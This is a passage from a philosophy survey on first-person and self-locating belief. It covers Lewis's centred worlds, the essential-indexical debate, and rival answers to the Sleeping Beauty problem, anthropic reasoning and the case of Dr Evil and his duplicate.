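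A property then corresponds to a set of centred worlds, and an ordinary proposition is a special case:

- being F: all triples (*w*, *i*, *t*) such that individual *i* is F in world *w* at time *t*
- living in a world where *p* is true: all triples (*w*, *i*, *t*) such that *p* is true in *w*

Membership in the second set does not depend on *i* or *t*. To believe that the glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. The time *t* is included because of cases like Lewis's insomniac, who knows that he spends the whole night awake wondering what time it is but does not know that it is now 3:49.

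The centres matter when an amnesiac has to decide what to do. In Lewis's example, Lingens has worked out that he is in either the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or the Widener library, where it is up. He also knows that each library has a lost amnesiac in it. If both amnesiacs go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one at Widener doesn't. Lingens needs to distinguish these outcomes to know whether to go down. A set of worlds can't distinguish them, because both happen in the same world, but a set of centred worlds can. One can spread degrees of belief over centred worlds in much the same way as over ordinary ones.

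Lewis also explained what Quintus believed while writing the biography. On his account, someone ascribes a property to another person by way of a relation to that person. Quintus ascribed to himself the property of having studied exactly one such hero, who had suffered a hundred wounds. The man he had studied was Quintus, so in a sense he believed of himself that he had suffered the wounds, but he did not ascribe to himself the property of having suffered them.

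Lewis and Perry disagree less than they seem to. Both discuss Heimson, a madman who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Perry says that Hume and Heimson are in the same state but believe different things, one true and one false. Lewis says that they believe the same thing, since each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, but that only Hume has the property. Lewis was sure that Perry's scheme worked as well as his, and showed how to translate his own claims into it, objecting only that it was more complicated.

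### Agreeing with someone who says "I"

The extra complication is useful for explaining communication. Suppose that Quintus tells the nurse "I am hungry" and she believes him. It's natural to say that she now believes what he believes. But if he believes it by ascribing hunger to himself, and she does the same, she will believe that she herself is hungry. For Lewis, she instead ascribes to herself something like the property of looking after a hungry man. For Perry, they both believe that Quintus is hungry, but in different ways.

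Robert Stalnaker argued that we can keep ordinary propositions as the objects of belief, because ignorance about who one is always involves ignorance about what the world is like. When Quintus wonders whether he is the hero, we can say he is wondering whether the thought he is now having is the hero's. In some possible worlds it is, while in others the hero died in battle and somebody else is having the thought. When Quintus learns who he is, he rules out the worlds where the hero died.

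The two gods are harder for this view, since they seem to know everything about their world. A defender can say that there are two worlds exactly alike except that the gods have changed places, and that neither god knows which world is actual. Lewis anticipated this and replied that even if the god on the tallest mountain knows he is in the first world, he might still be living on either of the two mountains there. But Stalnaker's defender can deny that the god could know this much. To know that the first world is actual, he would have to know that the one having *this* thought is on the tallest mountain, and then he would know where he is. The example does not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether it is possible. Stalnaker's answer also requires accepting worlds that differ only in who is who.

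Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, side with Stalnaker and argue that the problem of agreement is much worse for Lewis than people had realized. If agreeing meant ascribing the same property to oneself, Heimson would agree with Hume, although one is right and the other wrong. They argue that on any better definition, there are many cases in which nobody could know what to believe in order to agree with someone else. Lewis's view would then imply that some beliefs cannot be communicated, but we don't seem to find such beliefs in practice.

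Caie and Ninan keep self-ascription but explain it as belief in a proposition, and they consider two candidates. On the first, for Quintus to ascribe heroism to himself is just for him to believe, *de re*, that Quintus is a hero. Unless one understands "*de re*" more strictly than usual, this seems to bring back the old difficulty, since the biographer already had a belief of that kind. Caie and Ninan prefer the second candidate, which explains self-ascription as belief in a particular *de dicto* proposition. Any such proposition has to pass Castañeda's test, which requires that Quintus be unable to believe it without thinking "I am the war hero".

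### Is there really a special problem?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think all this effort is unnecessary. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), which de Ponte quotes at length in *Demystifying the Myth*, they say that "the entire topic is an illusion". They argue that replacing *any* expression with another for the same thing can spoil an explanation of what somebody did. To show this, they retell the shopper's story with "Clark Kent" and "Superman" in place of "John Perry" and "I".

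One can do the same with Quintus. A pensions officer wants to pay the war hero, but he walks past bed 4 every morning until he learns that the man in it is the hero. Then he stops and pays him. His new belief that the man in bed 4 deserves a pension explains why he stops, whereas he already believed that the hero deserved one when he was walking past. This looks like the familiar puzzle of one man under two descriptions, and it arises without any use of "I".

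But if Quintus learns what the officer has learned, that the hero is the man in bed 4, this will not help him claim his pension until he also learns "I am the man in bed 4". The officer relies on a first-person belief too. He stops at the right place because he knows that bed 4 is the one in front of him.

A sceptic can answer that explanations of action have to stop somewhere. Even the thought "I should get up" will not move Quintus's legs unless he is built so that such thoughts move his own body. Perhaps a man could be built so that "The man in bed 4 should get up" had the same effect. But if the nurses moved him to bed 5, he would still get up whenever he thought that the man in bed 4 should. If instead the thought moved him to get up only when he himself should, whichever bed he was in, "the man in bed 4" would have become his way of saying "I".

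It would not have to be an *indexical*, however. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan (1990) denies that an agent generally has to take account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. A person could have a private mental name for himself, connected to his own muscles, that never referred to anyone else. That seems right, but it is an objection to mental indexicals and does not explain Quintus's discovery.

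De Ponte, who is firmly on Perry's side, adds that the Superman story shows one person thinking of the same thing in different ways, but has no counterpart for Hume and Heimson, who believe different things in the same way. Cappelen and Dever set that example aside as irrelevant. The bear case shows why it matters. Perry and his companion can agree on every fact about Perry, under every name, and both want him to live, yet it is still reasonable for them to do different things. The sceptic can reply that they have different abilities, since only Perry can make Perry curl up. This is a good reply about the bear, but not about Quintus, who can do the same things before and after he learns who he is. The sceptic still needs to find a belief that Quintus acquires, could state without "I" or any similar word, and would act on by going to the pension office. Castañeda's method supplies a counterexample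 to each obvious candidate.

Perry replied partly that his critics had misread him. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says he never claimed that people need indexicals to think or act. In his example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a meeting starts at noon, looks at her watch, and runs off saying "The Promotion Committee meeting starts now". The word "now" is essential for explaining to Fred why she is running, but it need not have any counterpart in her mind. Perry adds that Castañeda called "I" and "now" essential for a different reason, namely that no other expressions can define them. The misreading is understandable, since Perry had written in 1979 that beliefs about who and where one is "seem essentially indexical".

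He also replied that Cappelen and Dever confuse the truth of a sentence with the information it conveys. On his view, replacing "I" with "John Perry" never makes a true sentence false, even in a report of what somebody believes, but only makes it less useful as an explanation. A sceptic could restate the objection in terms of usefulness, because replacing one ordinary name with another can have the same effect. Castañeda could not have given this reply, since his case for he\* depends on reports that do change from true to false.

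## How should someone assign probabilities when unsure who or where he is?

Lingens, the amnesiac lost in a library, may think he is more likely to be at Stanford than at Widener. Whether he goes down or up could depend on how much more likely he thinks Stanford is. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a *credence* and measure it from 0 to 1.

Castañeda's papers on he\* concern the logic of reports, not probability. Lewis extended the discussion to probability in 1979, when he asked what would happen to decision theory if all belief were self-ascription. He answered "very little", because people would simply spread their credence over centred worlds instead of possible worlds. Lingens's credence that he is at Stanford is then the total credence he gives to centred worlds whose marked individual is at Stanford.

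Many later writers took Lewis to mean that people should also revise these credences by the usual rule, *conditionalization*, which sets the credence in any possibility excluded by new information to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. Schwarz, in *Lewis on updating and self-location*, is not sure that Lewis meant this. The question matters because the best-known puzzle in this area is about how to revise such credences.

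### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. All the wakings feel the same, and she knows the whole plan. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

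It is tempting to say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. But if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued for 1/3 without relying on repetition. On waking, Beauty knows that she is in one of three situations:

- H1: heads, and it is Monday
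- T1: tails, and it is Monday
- T2: tails, and it is Tuesday

Elga's argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose she learned that the coin had landed tails. She would then be in T1 or T2, which feel exactly alike and belong to the same possible world, so she should give them equal credence. Hence P(T1) = P(T2).
2. The researchers don't need the coin until Monday night, so suppose they toss it then. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would be wondering about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Hence P(H1) = P(T1).
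3. The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3. Only H1 involves heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

Oddly, Beauty could have predicted this on Sunday. Her credence in heads should have been 1/2 then, yet she knew it would be 1/3 when she woke on Monday, though she would have learned nothing about which world is actual and forgotten nothing. Elga accepts this. On Sunday, the time had no bearing on how the coin would land. It does when she wakes, because her credence in heads is 1/2 supposing it is Monday and 0 supposing it is Tuesday, so her overall credence must be between the two.

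Lewis replied in 2001. He accepted the first step but not the second. In his view Beauty should change her credence in heads only if she gets new evidence that bears on it, and waking up is no such evidence. So P(H1) stays at 1/2, and T1 and T2 share the other half, with 1/4 each. If she then learns that it is Monday, she should conditionalize:

P(heads, given Monday) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

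If the toss is still to come, she should therefore be two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads. Lewis accepted this too. He thought that credence should match a known chance only if one has no evidence about the outcome itself, and that "it is Monday" is such evidence because it rules out a waking that happens only after tails. This is hard to believe, because a researcher at her bedside also knows that it is Monday and that the coin is fair, and the researcher's credence in heads should surely be 1/2.

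"Double halfers" avoid the result by keeping the credence in heads at 1/2 throughout. Meacham's (2006) rule allows this by dividing credence first among possible worlds and then among the centres within each world. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, the quarter she had given to T2 all goes to T1, which is in the same world. This means giving up ordinary conditionalization, which would pass some of that quarter to heads. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, also thinks both standard camps are mistaken and proposes a hybrid.

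| | H1 | T1 | T2 | Credence in heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Betting is one way to try to settle the matter. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay $4 for a ticket worth $10 if the coin landed heads. A halfer values the ticket at $5 and buys it. She gains $6 on heads but loses $8 over two wakings on tails, so on average she loses $1 per experiment. A thirder values the ticket at $3.33 and declines. More generally, Conitzer (2015) proves in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that in games where the payoff from each waking doesn't depend on what Beauty does at the others, thirders always maximize their expected winnings and halfers sometimes do not.

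The proof assumes *causal decision theory*, under which Beauty considers only what her present choice will cause. A halfer could instead reason that if she buys a ticket now, she almost certainly buys one at every waking. She would then expect to lose $1, so she would decline.

Conitzer also gives a reason to distrust winnings as a test of credences. In one game, Beauty always wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she assumes that she presses the same button on both other days, whether Left or Right, she gains $100 by pressing Right today. So she presses Right every day and gets $100, when pressing Left every day would have earned her $200. Conitzer then adds a coin toss that very probably leads to this game and otherwise leads to one that rewards pressing Left.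 A Beauty who mistakenly thought the second game very probable would press Left and earn more, but nobody would conclude that her credences were correct.

Recent papers still disagree. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 and argues that counting wakings gives the weight of an event, not its probability. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) reaches 1/3, as Elga did. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) gives Beauty a different goal, growing her wealth as fast as possible, and finds that her betting strategy is the same before and during the experiment.

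### One person or two

The same split appears when the coin toss determines how many people there are. Suppose someone creates one person, in room 1, if the coin lands heads, and two people, in rooms 1 and 2, if it lands tails. The rooms look the same from inside. You wake up in one of them, knowing this setup.

This is a problem in *anthropics*, the study of what one can infer from one's own existence and position. Two rules, both named by Nick Bostrom, give different answers. The *self-sampling assumption* is that one should reason as if one were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist, or from some suitable class of them. The *self-indication assumption* is that one's own existence is a reason to favour possibilities with more observers, in proportion to their number. If P(*w*) is the prior probability of world *w*, and N(*w*) is the number of people in it whom you might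 be, then your credence in being a particular one of them is:

- with self-sampling alone: P(*w*) / N(*w*)
- with self-indication added: proportional to P(*w*), however many others there are

Self-sampling alone gives the halfer's credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and your credence in heads rises to 2/3 once you see that you are in room 1. Adding self-indication gives the thirder's credences of 1/3 each, and seeing that you are in room 1 then raises your credence in heads to 1/2.

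The cases are not quite the same, because Lewis could tell Beauty to keep her credence from Sunday, while a newly created person has no earlier credence to keep. Someone who favours 1/2 has to say that the chance of heads is the right starting point even for a person who would exist whether the coin landed heads or tails only if he is in room 1. Someone who favours 1/3 has to explain how a person's own existence can be evidence for him when nobody could observe that he did not exist.

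Larger numbers make both rules look worse. Suppose that tails produces a million people. Under self-sampling alone, a person who learns that he is in room 1 should be about 99.9999 per cent sure of heads, even if the coin toss is tomorrow. In the *doomsday argument*, similar reasoning from our place in the order of human births leads to the conclusion that humanity probably won't last very long. Self-indication avoids these results, but it implies that a person who knows only the set-up should give heads a credence of about one in a million. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" applies this reasoning to physics and tells physicists not to bother with an experiment because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

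### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Both rules divide credence within a single world in the same way. Elga defended this way of dividing it in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). He called two centred worlds *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres cannot tell their situations apart. His principle of indifference is that similar centred worlds should get equal credence.

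In Elga's example, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. It has made a duplicate of him, in a replica of his base, reading the same message. It will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but by Elga's principle he should give a credence of 1/2 to being one, so he should surrender. Elga was not entirely comfortable with this. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all with experiences like his own and all facing torture if they *did* surrender. His enemies could then make thousands of duplicates, and so on.

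The principle does not settle Sleeping Beauty, because it applies to T1 and T2 but not to H1 and T1, which belong to different worlds. Even its application to T1 and T2 is open to dispute. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), Builes defends indifference within a world, but according to *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026), he prefers something like a version limited to people who exist at the same time. That version would apply to Dr Evil but not to Beauty's Monday and Tuesday.

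### Is Quintus unsure about himself or about the world?

Quintus does not know that he is the war hero, but his uncertainty differs from Dr Evil's. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) calls uncertainty *purely* self-locating if all the centred worlds in question belong to one possible world, as they do for Dr Evil, and only *superficially* self-locating if they belong to different ones. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has superficial uncertainty, because in each possible world she wakes at just one time. Learning the time tells her how long a certain person slept. Sleeping Beauty's uncertainty is a mixture of the two kinds.

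Quintus's uncertainty about who he is seems to be mostly ordinary uncertainty about the world. In some possible worlds the man in bed 4 is the hero, and in others the hero died in battle and the man in bed 4 is somebody else. The nurse can also be unsure which of these is true. If she and Quintus both know that the hero is one of ten unidentified patients, they can both start with a credence of 1/10 that he is the man in bed 4, and both should raise it because of the hundred scars. Quintus also relies on the belief "I am the man in bed 4", which he doesn't doubt. So a belief can be irreducibly first-personal in Castañeda's sense even though the uncertainty about it is uncertainty about the world.

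Adlam argues that uncertainty is pure only if the candidates have indistinguishable experiences. If one of two duplicates had sore eyes, she could ask which room the duplicate with sore eyes was in, and anyone else could ask the same question. Lewis's two gods meet the condition only if nothing in their experience tells them apart, and Lewis suggested that both might have an equally perfect view of their whole world. For Quintus to meet it, someone would have to duplicate him, with his scars and his amnesia, and then tell both men everything except which of them was the original.

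### Do any credences have to be right?

In *Questioning Self-Location* (2026), Adlam argues that in the pure case rationality requires only obeying the laws of probability. Part of the argument concerns action. Adlam imagines seven duplicates who wake with hair in the seven colours of the rainbow and have to bet on their own colour before they can look. If they want to maximize their total winnings, they should bet as if each colour had a probability of 1/7. But if the red-haired duplicate will die before she can enjoy her winnings, they may prefer to ignore her and should then bet as if red had a probability of 0 and each other colour 1/6. Once they have chosen a goal, no further evidence could bear on which credences serve it best, so their credences only reflect how much they care about each duplicate.

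That may be right about bets, but a duplicate can wonder what colour her hair is without betting on it, and not caring about the red-haired duplicate doesn't seem to make her less likely to be that duplicate. Adlam's other argument addresses this case by comparing duplicates with dice. We give each face of a die a probability of 1/6, rather than giving 1/2 to "one" and 1/2 to "not one", because of how people throw dice. But no process puts a person in one duplicate rather than another, so nothing makes it correct to count each duplicate equally. One could weight them by body mass instead. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes 2026) compares the situation to a dartboard at which nobody is throwing darts. The board's symmetry gives no reason to expect a dart in one place or another.

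They use the comparison against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Some of its defenders try to derive the probabilities of quantum theory from an observer's uncertainty about which branch he is in. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are about where we are among the branches.

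Builes replies to Adlam that departing from indifference forces you and your duplicate to disagree. If you are more confident that you are the original, your duplicate, who has the same evidence, will be equally confident that he is the original. Adlam answers that this is a problem only if there is a single rational credence, which is the point at issue.

The strongest reply is an argument from Elga's 2004 paper, because it does not start by assuming indifference. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al. They also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and does not affect the duplication. Suppose one of the two men wakes and learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent. He would have the same information if the researchers had used the coin to decide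 which man to wake, and in that case 10 per cent is clearly right.

But this works only if the man started with equal credence in being Al and being the duplicate. Suppose he had been 90 per cent sure that he was Al. His credence in "heads and I am Al" would have been 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and his credence in "tails and I am the duplicate" would have been 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. On learning that one of these was true, he would become 50 per cent confident that a coin heavily biased towards tails had landed heads.

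Adlam agrees that he should end up at 10 per cent if the coin decides who wakes, since a physical process then determines the answer, but denies that his earlier conditional credence must match. This gives up the usual connection between what one believes on a supposition and what one should believe on learning it is true. Double halfers give up something similar, and Adlam thinks they are right about Sleeping Beauty. For anyone who wants to keep the connection, Elga's argument is a good reason to be indifferent between duplicates.

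Even if Elga is right about duplicates, this does not decide between self-sampling and self-indication, which disagree about how to compare worlds with different numbers of people in them. The irreducibility of first-person belief does not decide between them either. If Castañeda was right, no description of the world can replace beliefs such as "it is Monday" and "I am in room 1", so T1 and T2 are distinct possibilities even though they belong to one world. It does not follow that Beauty should give each of them a credence of a third, or of a quarter. Someone who rejects irreducibility has the same choice to make. Stalnaker, for example, could replace T1 and T2 with two possible worlds, one in which *this* thought occurs on Monday and one in which it occurs on Tuesday, but he would still have to decide how much credence to give each.
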